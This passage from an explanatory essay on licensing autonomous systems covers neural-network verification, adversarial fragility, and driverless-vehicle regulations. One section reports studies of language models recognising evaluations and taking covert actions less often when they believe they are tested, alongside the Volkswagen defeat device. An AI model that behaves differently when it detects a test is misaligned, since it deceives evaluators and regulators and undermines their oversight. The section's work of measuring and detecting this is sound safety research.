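The failure reports may also underrepresent complicated faults. If each variable takes five equally likely values, a fault that needs two particular settings appears about once in 25 uses, while one that needs ten appears about once in 9.8 million. Users would report the first kind far more often even if programmers introduced both kinds equally often. This underreporting matters less to a city that accepts rare failures than to one that wants a conclusive test suite.

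It is doubtful that the pattern holds for learned systems. In Kuhn's example of a two-factor fault in ordinary code, a single instruction checks both the altitude setting and the flow. Programmers seldom write an instruction that checks 50 variables, but a unit in a neural network may add up hundreds of inputs. Suppose a unit has 100 yes/no inputs and triggers a failure when at least 90 are "yes". A test suite can include every combination of values for any six inputs without including a test in which at least 90 are "yes".

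The NIST studies that established the pattern ran from 1999 to 2004, according to Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues. They are weak evidence about trained networks. Covering arrays are still a sensible way to choose tests for a network, because they ensure that low sun, a wet lens and a pushchair appear together at least once. To treat the result as conclusive, an authority would need records showing that failures of trained systems also depend on few conditions.

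### Proof in place of tests: ACAS Xu

The covering argument works best for a system with few inputs, known bounds and no long memory. An early version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, nearly fit this description. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of over two gigabytes. They wanted a smaller version for certified aircraft computers, so they replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together took up less than three megabytes.

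Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles that describe its position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out that these tests could not rule out faults between the tested inputs, so they tried to prove properties over whole ranges of inputs.

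Their method searches for an input that violates the property. Each network has 300 units that pass on a weighted sum only if it is positive. Once every unit is fixed as "on" or "off", the network is a set of linear equations, and a standard algorithm can determine whether any input in the range violates the property. But 300 units have 2^300 on/off patterns, too many to try one by one.

Bounds eliminate most of the cases. Suppose a unit calculates 2x − y + 0.5, where x lies between 0.5 and 1 and y between 0 and 1. The smallest possible result is 0.5, so the unit is always on and the search can skip the case where it is off. Katz and colleagues often had to try both cases for only about a tenth of the units before such bounds settled the rest. If the search finishes without finding a violation, the property holds for every input in the range, including infinitely many that nobody tested.

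| Property | Proved | Refuted | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit (low scores are better) | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored option | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 84 | 0 | 0 |
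| Six properties, each checked on one network | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers later judged the 35 refutations in the second row acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they may not recommend "clear of conflict" immediately even when the other aircraft is far away. The mistake was in the requirement. The other refutation exposed a real disagreement between a network and the original table, which the developers planned to correct by retraining.

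ACAS Xu is strong evidence that a bounded environment and behavioural requirements can make a conclusive result possible. It does not confirm the finite-suite hypothesis, because the proofs also required the networks' weights, and 1.5 million simulated encounters with the same requirements and bounds had not been conclusive. The proofs also concern the advice given for a single set of inputs, so someone still has to show that the sensors are accurate and that aircraft following the advice will not collide.

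### How large a network can be verified?

The proofs for the first property took more than four days of computing in 2017. By 2026, the ACAS Xu networks had become a routine exercise in an annual competition for verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 checks, with a limit of about two minutes per check. The competition's main track also grew from 16 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 24 in 2026.

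These are the results of the best tool on four of the 2026 sets:

| System | Claim | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (300 units per network) | Advice is correct across ranges of five inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Controllers with two to six state variables | The system stays safe from every state in a certified set | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Image classifier (138 million parameters) | Small changes to chosen pixels do not change the label of one picture | 18 | 0 | 0 |
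| Traffic-sign classifiers (0.9 to 1.8 million parameters) | Small changes to all pixels do not change the label of one picture | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to what can be proved. The largest network in the table passed every check, but each proof covers only small changes to one picture, not views of the same object from another angle. Proving that a network recognises every pedestrian would first require defining "contains a pedestrian" as a condition on its 150,528 pixel values, which nobody knows how to do.

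The controller proofs are closer to a licence claim. They show that every state in the certified set satisfies the safety constraints and leads to another state in the set. Repeating the step extends the result to histories of any length, including the long histories that make testing impossible. But these systems have at most six state variables, and the proof relies on a model of how the machine moves. If a wet surface makes the real machine slide further than the model predicts, the result no longer applies.

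The tools can also be wrong. The overall winner gave one incorrect answer or invalid counterexample in the main track, the fourth-placed tool gave 94, and a new, unfinished tool gave 955. When tools give conflicting answers, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if they can reproduce it. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds a violation. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. A licensing authority would then have less reason to rely on a tool's reputation.

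### Small changes that flip the output

An ordinary test result may be weak evidence of how a system handles nearby inputs. The three traffic-sign classifiers labelled between 82 and 96 per cent of German test images correctly, but in 36 of the 45 checks the best tool found a small pixel change that produced the wrong label.

Barely visible changes to a picture can mislead a network partly because their effects add up. Suppose a unit adds up 150,528 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes every pixel by 1/255 in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by about 5.9. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out and the typical effect would be about 0.015, almost 400 times smaller. Testers who add random noise to their pictures could therefore conclude that the network is stable when a deliberate change would easily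 mislead it.

How much this fragility matters for a licence depends on who can influence the inputs. Random noise is very unlikely to match an attacker's pattern, so a network that an attacker could fool may still fail rarely on ordinary streets. A random sample of real trips measures that failure rate without assuming that similar inputs produce similar outputs. But a military drone faces opponents, and anyone may put stickers on a sign that a car's cameras can see. In these cases, the failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to the failures an opponent could cause.

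Developers can train networks to resist small changes, but current methods make the networks less accurate. On a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, one network in the competition labelled 83.5 per cent correctly. For 66.0 per cent of the pictures, a tool could also prove that the network would still give the correct label if each pixel changed by up to 2/255. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labelled only 57.2 per cent correctly, with proofs for 35.5 per cent. An authority that required provable stability would, for now, have to accept more errors on unaltered pictures.

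### Learning and updates after the test

Even a perfect test result applies only to the machine the testers examined. In the technical volume by Tate and colleagues, Edmonson and Chaki wrote that a continuously learning system was unlikely to keep the performance and limitations it had when first certified.

The covering argument gives a condition under which old test results still hold after an update. If a system passed with a margin of at least 0.1 everywhere, and the update reduces the margin by less than 0.1 everywhere, the new version also passes everywhere. A small change to the weights does not guarantee that the margin falls by less than 0.1, because later layers may amplify the change. Limiting the update to a narrow purpose does not guarantee it either. A Waymo release with a narrow purpose led cars to pass stopped school buses.

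A regression test, in which testers repeat old tests on the new version, checks part of the condition. But if the developers also used a fixed suite to tune the update, that suite may miss every new fault, a problem known as the pesticide paradox, so testers also need a fresh random sample.

Testers can compare many more cases by feeding recorded sensor data to both the old and new versions. They need an oracle only where the outputs differ. Three million randomly chosen recordings without a difference would give 95 per cent confidence that the versions differ in fewer than one such situation in a million. But the pedestrians in the recordings were reacting to the old version. If the new version sets off half a second earlier, pedestrians will respond differently and soon produce situations that are not in the recordings.

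### Systems that behave differently when tested

Results can also fail to carry over because a system detects when it is being tested and behaves differently. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests from signals such as speed and steering wheel position. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

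The cars were deliberately built like the critic's rival machine, so they passed on every tested history but behaved unacceptably elsewhere. More laboratory tests of the same kind would only have added misleading evidence. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment aboard.

A language model may learn to recognise tests from its training, without anyone programming it to do so. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported an attempt to train OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions. In their tests, the rate of such actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also reasoned more often that it was being tested. When the researchers altered this reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model believed it was in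 a test and more common if it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests. They collected 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model questions such as whether a record came from an evaluation. They calculated how often a model would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, for which guessing would give 50 per cent. The models scored between 76 and 89 per cent, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

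These scores measure what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet spontaneously reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in one set of tests, and that such statements rose from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model may also recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it studied, a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activations.

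The evidence on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models which say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would. It also cites work by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. But it also describes an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

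A model's ability to recognise tests could greatly weaken the evidence from a faultless run. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but never mistakes real use for a test. Only one test in five is then informative, so 2,995 faultless tests count as 599 and support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 200 instead of one in 1,000. If the model recognised 99 per cent of the tests, only about 30 would count, too few to rule out a failure rate of 9 per cent.

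### Hidden tests, frozen versions and comparisons with use

Keeping the tests secret prevents developers from fitting a system to them, and replacing the tests regularly limits the damage if details leak. But the tests can still differ from real use in ways a system can detect. Volkswagen's software might have recognised a test even if the sequence of speeds had been secret, because a car on laboratory rollers changes speed without any steering.

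For language models, testers can build tests from real conversations by removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that this left traces of the model that wrote the original conversation, even when they regenerated the last nine messages. They recommend that testers who measure whether a model recognises a test use real conversations from the same family of models where possible. This makes the measurement more accurate but does not prevent recognition.

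To address learning and updates, the authority can freeze the software by recording a digital fingerprint of the approved version and requiring the firm to run only that version until the authority approves another. A known fault then stays in service until the next approval. The system's behaviour may still change, because an agent whose weights never change may keep notes from earlier tasks and act on them later.

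Observing a system in ordinary use is the strongest check on whether it recognises tests and behaves differently in them, as the road measurements of Volkswagen's cars demonstrated. If its behaviour in routine situations does not match its test results, the authority has reason to distrust the staged tests of dangerous situations too. Observation cannot replace those staged tests, because an authority should not wait for a child to run into the road to find out how a robot responds.

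### How to check a carry-over assumption

No experiment could settle this question for all autonomous systems, but a licensing authority can ask for evidence about a particular system. Before testing, the firm would state its assumption, such as a value for L and the region that its tests cover. An independent examiner would then try inputs in that region, some drawn at random and others chosen to break the assumption. A single violation would refute the assumption. If the random inputs produced no violations, the examiner could put an upper limit on how common violations are likely to be in the region. That would not prove the assumption, but it would be better evidence than the firm's assurance alone.

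Even partial verification could reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a tool proves that the robot behaves acceptably in situations that make up 95 per cent of its use. To support a limit of one failure in 1,000 overall, the testers then need to show only that the robot fails in fewer than 2 per cent of the remaining situations. That takes 149 faultless random tests from those situations, compared with 2,995 from all situations without the proof. However, the firm would need proofs about whole situations, and current proofs about images cover only slight changes to particular pictures.

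The case for combinatorial testing lacks a collection of failures of trained systems, sorted by how many conditions each failure needed. To build one, investigators would have to remove conditions one at a time until the failure disappeared. They would also have to search for failures that need many conditions, in addition to collecting those that users reported.

To check whether a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, the authority would need to compare its performance on tests and on matched tasks from real use, judged by people who do not know which is which. If the system failed in 1 per cent of tests and 2 per cent of real tasks, the authority would need about 2,300 of each for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. It would have to repeat the comparison for new versions, since the newer models in each commercial family have so far been better at recognising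 tests.

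## The tests by which driverless vehicles are approved

Authorities have begun to approve driverless vehicles before engineers have settled whether behavioural requirements can be complete, whether the bounds on the environment hold or whether test results carry over. Finite tests have a precedent, because most countries use them to license human drivers.

### Why a short test is enough for people

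A practical driving test in Britain involves about 40 minutes of driving, and a candidate can pass with up to 15 minor faults but no serious or dangerous ones. Examiners watch a few manoeuvres and assume that the candidate wants to avoid injury and has ordinary human capacities, such as recognising a cyclist from behind and guessing that a child may follow a ball into the road. Long experience with earlier drivers supports this regularity assumption. Examiners don't use the test to measure how often someone will crash over a lifetime, because 40 minutes is far too short for that.

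EE Times' *When Your Teenage Robot Can Drive* (2019) observes that society expects human drivers to be mature enough to anticipate what might happen next on the road. It also quotes a newspaper essay's claim that driving tests exist because "people differ in their skills and abilities". The test therefore concentrates on the abilities that vary between candidates and leaves out those that nearly all of them share.

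Driverless cars with the same software and hardware should behave much alike, so one thorough examination can serve a whole fleet. In this respect they are easier to examine than learner drivers. But examiners can't assume that a car has common sense, as they can with a learner.

The human driving test is also only part of the basis for a licence. The Institute for Defense Analyses points out that authorities in effect license a car and its driver as a team, within restricted limits. The car's certificate covers the machinery, and the driver supplies the judgement. The division is similar in aviation. According to *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, naval officials certify that an aircraft is safe in the hands of a qualified pilot, but qualifying the pilot is "largely a trust process", in which a commanding officer decides whether to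 trust the pilot's decisions in abnormal conditions. In the professions, an authority may check a candidate's education and training as well as the examination result, according to *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 18* (2026).

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, has proposed adapting human licensing examinations to certify autonomous systems. Such an examination could keep an independent examiner and a route the candidate has not rehearsed. It would also have to test the perception and judgement that examiners take for granted in people, so it would take much longer than 40 minutes unless engineers could verify those abilities another way.

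Graduated licensing, which restricts new drivers at first, is harder to apply to driverless cars. *Should Autonomous Cars Have to Pass a Driver's Exam?* reports that Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan gave a mixed answer on whether to do so, partly because such cars would not benefit from it as people do. Unlike a learner, a fixed release of software does not improve by driving. Restrictions on a machine still make sense where the evidence is better for some conditions than for others, which was the reason Tate and colleagues gave for licensing in stages.

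*Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) offers another argument for driving examinations, suggesting that familiar routines of this kind may build more trust than technical checklists. That may be true, but an examination can lead the public to trust a car whose failures the test cannot detect.

### From manoeuvres to a list of competencies

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry body, recommends that developers break the driving task into an elementary set of behaviours and derive measurements for each. Following another car and giving way at a junction might be two of these behaviours. A real situation may require several at once, so a car that can do each separately may still fail when it has to combine them, just as the reconnaissance drone could fail in strong wind among poles.

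AVSC claims only that competence across a broad set of behaviours increases confidence in a baseline of safety. It calls the assessment "a starting point for additional assessment" and expects manufacturers to use the results in a wider case for safety.

### A licensing test in 14 scenarios

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) turned the idea of a driving exam into a detailed procedure. It combines a Driver Licensing Test in controlled scenarios with a Driving Intelligence Test in simulated traffic. An independent tester could run both without knowing how the car works inside.

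The Driver Licensing Test comes close to the finite-suite hypothesis in practice. Its bounded environment was American city streets with a 30 mph limit, by day, in sunny or cloudy weather. Liu and colleagues chose 14 scenarios from an existing library, including a car cutting in, a pedestrian crossing the road and a merge at a roundabout. The scenarios represent 71.5 per cent of crashes in that environment. A driverless car could therefore score perfectly without being tested on the scenarios that account for more than a quarter of crashes, and it may also crash in ways that human drivers seldom do. Liu and colleagues say they chose the 14 to demonstrate the method and do not claim the set is comprehensive.

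Liu and colleagues then turned each scenario into concrete cases. A cut-in has two variables, the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds. For each combination, they calculated how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, and compared this with human braking in 11,701 recorded cut-ins. A case is high-risk if it requires harder braking than about 99 per cent of those recordings, medium-risk if it requires harder braking than 90 to 99 per cent, and low-risk if it requires harder braking than 20 to 90 per cent. They left out cases that require little or no response and those where a collision is unavoidable. They divided the remaining range into cells, smaller where the risk was high, and tested the centre of each.

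The car attempts every case three times. One collision fails the case, and one failed case in any scenario fails the whole test.

Liu and colleagues ran the test in simulation on Autoware.Universe, open-source software for driverless cars. It passed six of the 14 scenarios. (One passage of the preprint gives eight, but the detailed results support six.)

| Scenario | Cases | Cases with a collision |
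|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 40 | 0 |
| Pedestrian on a marked crossing | 50 | 0 |
| Pedestrian crossing elsewhere | 33 | 26 |
| Another car cuts in | 46 | 14 |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 51 | 51 |
| Joining a roundabout | 40 | 0 |
| Another car joins the roundabout | 74 | 55 |
| All 14 scenarios | 723 | 224 |

A human driver who stops for a pedestrian on a crossing can also recognise the same pedestrian ten metres further along, but testers cannot assume this of a driverless vehicle. In the two pedestrian scenarios, Autoware avoided every collision on the crossing but hit the pedestrian in most of the cases elsewhere. In one of these collisions, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, which Liu and colleagues rated as low-risk, but the car braked late and too gently.

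The pass mark is strict only about collisions. Autoware passed the roundabout merge and the marked crossing although it reacted more slowly than three-quarters of human drivers. A car that stopped for no reason could also pass many cases, since stopping rarely causes a collision when the only other vehicle's movements are fixed in advance.

Three attempts at a case also provide little evidence about a system that does not always respond in the same way. A car that crashes in one attempt out of ten has a 73 per cent chance of completing all three without crashing. With 95 per cent confidence, three successes rule out only crash rates above 63 per cent for that case. The whole suite of 2,169 attempts provides much more evidence about the average crash rate over all the cases, but that average depends on which cases the testers chose and is not a crash rate on real streets.

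### Why the same researchers added simulated traffic

Liu and colleagues consider predetermined scenarios insufficient on their own. One reason is that driverless cars rely on trained networks whose behaviour can vary, so testers need an estimate of the overall crash rate. Another is that the scenarios begin when the danger already exists, so they show whether a car can brake for a driver who cuts in, but not whether it had been lingering in that driver's blind spot. A fixed list also contains only dangers that somebody has thought of.

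In the Driving Intelligence Test, the car drives complete laps of a simulated Mcity among other vehicles that respond to it. The route includes traffic lights, roundabouts and a main road. Each lap begins differently, which makes it harder for a developer to fit the software to the test. The simulator uses the weighting method of Feng and colleagues to save time.

Over about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about a thousand times the rate of 3.00 per million miles for human drivers in Michigan.

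A human-style driving test of 40 minutes at 20 mph covers about 13 miles. A car that crashes once every 332 miles, a thousand times as often as the average driver, has a 96 per cent chance of covering that distance in ordinary traffic without a crash. An examiner might fail it for hesitation or poor positioning, but a crash-free test would be almost no evidence that the car was safe.

The laps also exposed faults that the scenarios had not. At one small roundabout, Autoware froze if another car edged in at a particular relative position. Its developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it. At a junction, the software stopped at a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive on.

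The estimated crash rate has several weaknesses. Liu and colleagues gave the software the true positions of other vehicles instead of making it find them with cameras, so the rate does not include errors in perception. Their simulated human drivers crash because they sometimes stop paying attention, and the researchers set how often this happens to match five years of Michigan crash records. The resulting rate of 2.93 crashes per million miles is close to the real figure, but this shows mainly that the fitting worked. The estimate also leaves out laps on which the car became stuck, so Autoware was not penalised for freezing at a roundabout. Finally, Autoware was so much worse than human drivers that even a crude test could have detected the difference, so a car with a crash rate close to theirs would be a harder trial of the method.

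Liu and colleagues also tried part of the licensing test on a real Tesla running version 12.5.5 of the Full Self-Driving software. A robotic platform carried a dummy car in one scenario and a dummy child in the other. The Tesla passed all ten cases. They presented this as a demonstration that the procedure works on a track, but ten passes are far too few to support a licence.

### Lane keeping under UN Regulation 157

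UN Regulation 157, the first international approval rule for a car that drives itself, concerns the narrow task of automated lane keeping. The original 2020 version allowed the system to operate at up to 60 kilometres per hour, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. A human driver had to be ready to take over on request. According to the United Nations (2020), the regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties.

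Some of its requirements are as exact as the finite-suite hypothesis could ask for. Suppose a slower car cuts in and keeps a constant speed, and let v be the difference between the two speeds in metres per second. The system must avoid a collision if the time left before impact, when the other car enters the lane, is more than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds.

The formula allows 0.35 seconds for the system to respond, then assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared. If the vehicles' speeds differ by 10 metres per second, the limit is a time to collision of about 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The vehicle closes 3.5 metres of this gap before it brakes and loses its extra speed over the remaining 8.3 metres. At smaller gaps, the regulation allows for a collision being unavoidable.

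The listed tests cover keeping to the lane, stopping for an obstacle, following another vehicle, responding when another vehicle cuts in, and detecting a stationary obstacle when the vehicle ahead swerves away. The approval authority's testers choose the speeds and distances and may add to this minimum set, which makes it harder for a maker to prepare for known values. Even for this narrow task, the regulation also requires an audit of how the maker has handled safety in design and operation.

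Even a narrow driving task can vary from place to place. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes a proposed amendment under which makers would summarise, for each territory where a system can operate, how they assessed the traffic rules and tested the system. Industry groups support sharing these documents but object to having to announce an approval to other countries in advance.

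### Driverless vehicles under EU Regulation 2022/1426

The European Union's 2022 rule applies to vehicles with no human driver to fall back on. Régnier and colleagues list the three uses it covers: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, carrying them along a fixed route between two points, and parking automatically in a predefined car park. The rule's performance requirements fall into 12 groups, including ordinary traffic, critical situations, behaviour at the edge of the operational design domain, and vehicle failures. None of the requirements mentions artificial intelligence, so the same rules apply whether the maker uses a trained network or conventional code.

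The assessment starts from the scenarios most relevant to the vehicle's operational design domain. The European Commission explains in the regulation's preamble that, because automated driving systems are complex, the maker needs to supplement the tests with documents demonstrating that the system is free from unreasonable risk throughout its life. The maker must also have a safety management system, an organised way to find, control and follow up hazards. The regulation sets out how to judge the credibility of simulations and which events the maker must report once the vehicles are in service.

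Authorities needed help to apply the regulation consistently, because two of them could start from the same text and run different tests. The Commission published an interpretation of parts of the regulation in 2024 and added to that interpretation twice in 2025. The second addition (European Commission, 2025) concerns the tests that approval authorities conduct themselves and the description of the operational design domain.

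### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two regulations on automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. One is a global technical regulation, which countries put into effect through their own laws. The other is UN Regulation 185, under which participating countries would recognise each other's approvals.

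After the World Forum voted for Regulation 185, the United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object. It therefore cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

The January draft's central requirement is broad. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, a system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The maker has to support this with a safety case, a dependability case about safety. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the safety case as the core of the draft. Makers must combine simulation, track tests and driving on public roads. Authorities judge whether the test environments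 are suitable, and they may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

Japan's representative explained at a March meeting that the draft rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and reports on vehicles in use than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces the record of the meeting.

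Broad requirements still depend on definitions. In May, a month before the vote, experts were discussing whether "other road user" should include animals. The draft already covered animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour, but some experts asked whether including animals in the definition would require a car to respond to insects. They postponed the question until July. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also records a request to give the working group three more years to deal with unfinished items.

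One remaining problem is deciding when a simulation may replace a physical test. A workshop on this question, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, left open how to grade a simulation's credibility and how to allow for its uncertainty with a safety margin. Without answers, two manufacturers could submit the same number of simulated miles but very different amounts of evidence.

### Self-certification in the United States, and two national schemes

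In the United States, makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and federal law does not require a government examination before a vehicle goes on sale. Most of the standards concern equipment such as brakes, lamps and seat belts. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) describes a study of how 81 of them apply to automated vehicles and where makers might have trouble demonstrating compliance. The difficulty arises partly because the standards were written for vehicles with human drivers. For example, a test procedure may require someone to press a brake pedal that a driverless car does not have.

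A car can meet every federal standard without anyone having tested how it drives itself in traffic. The regulator relies on crash reports, investigations and recalls to find problems afterwards. Transport Topics' *Expert Proposes Driver's Test for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Henry Liu, who led the Michigan study, wants to add a basic competence test. He argues that it would not hold back companies that are ready for large-scale deployment, because they should pass it easily. That is plausible, but a test they all pass easily would mainly keep out the worst systems and could not rank the rest.

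American policy may change. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) asked for public comment on the UN draft, including on any conflicts with American standards. AAMVA (2026), the association of officials who license human drivers in North America, supported the draft's use of performance-based rather than prescriptive requirements. In October NHTSA gave the UN working group a document whose potential chapters, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), include the safety case and behavioural competencies.

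At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative described a national regulation that builds on the UN draft and adds more specific provisions (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Liu also names China and Europe as places where third parties already test driverless vehicles. Specific provisions make results easier to compare between makers, but they also give makers a clearer target to design for.

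Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a broad standard, the safety of careful and competent human drivers. It also makes a company legally responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives, which partly replaces the responsibility a human driver would bear.

### Where regulators accepted a fixed list

The clearest case of a fixed list accepted alone is equipment that assists a human driver. An American standard adopted in 2024, for instance, sets track tests for automatic emergency braking, and the maker certifies the result without a safety case. Regulators asked for more as the task widened and the human driver's role shrank:

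| Function | Role of listed tests | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking (US) | Sufficient for certification | A human drives |
| Motorway lane keeping (UN 157) | Minimum set, with values chosen by the testers | Safety audit; a human takes over on request |
| Driverless transport and parking (EU 2022/1426) | One part of the assessment | Maker's documents, safety management, reports from use |
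| Automated driving in general (UN 185) | Less weight on strict tests and pass marks | Safety case, audited safety management, monitoring |

This pattern would make sense if regulators thought that a fixed list of tests could support a narrow claim but not a broad one, and the Commission's remark about complexity supports that reading. But regulators had other reasons to avoid fixed tests. The UN rules had to suit countries that approve vehicles in advance, countries that rely on makers' own certificates, and Australia, which belongs to the agreement behind Regulation 185 but does not issue type approvals. The industry's representative praised the drafts for bridging these systems. A compulsory list of tests run by an approval authority would have been harder for all these countries to accept.

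Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal rather than a scientific assessment, in which an independent body determines whether a system complies with the regulations. A certificate can therefore be correct even if the regulations overlook a serious danger. The fact that Regulation 157 has 57 parties is good evidence that governments and manufacturers find its mix of tests and audit workable. Whether that mix is sufficient depends on how the approved cars perform, and there can be no performance record for Regulation 185 until it comes into force. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, also treats the new rules as the start of an evolving framework and not as the definitive validation of the technology.
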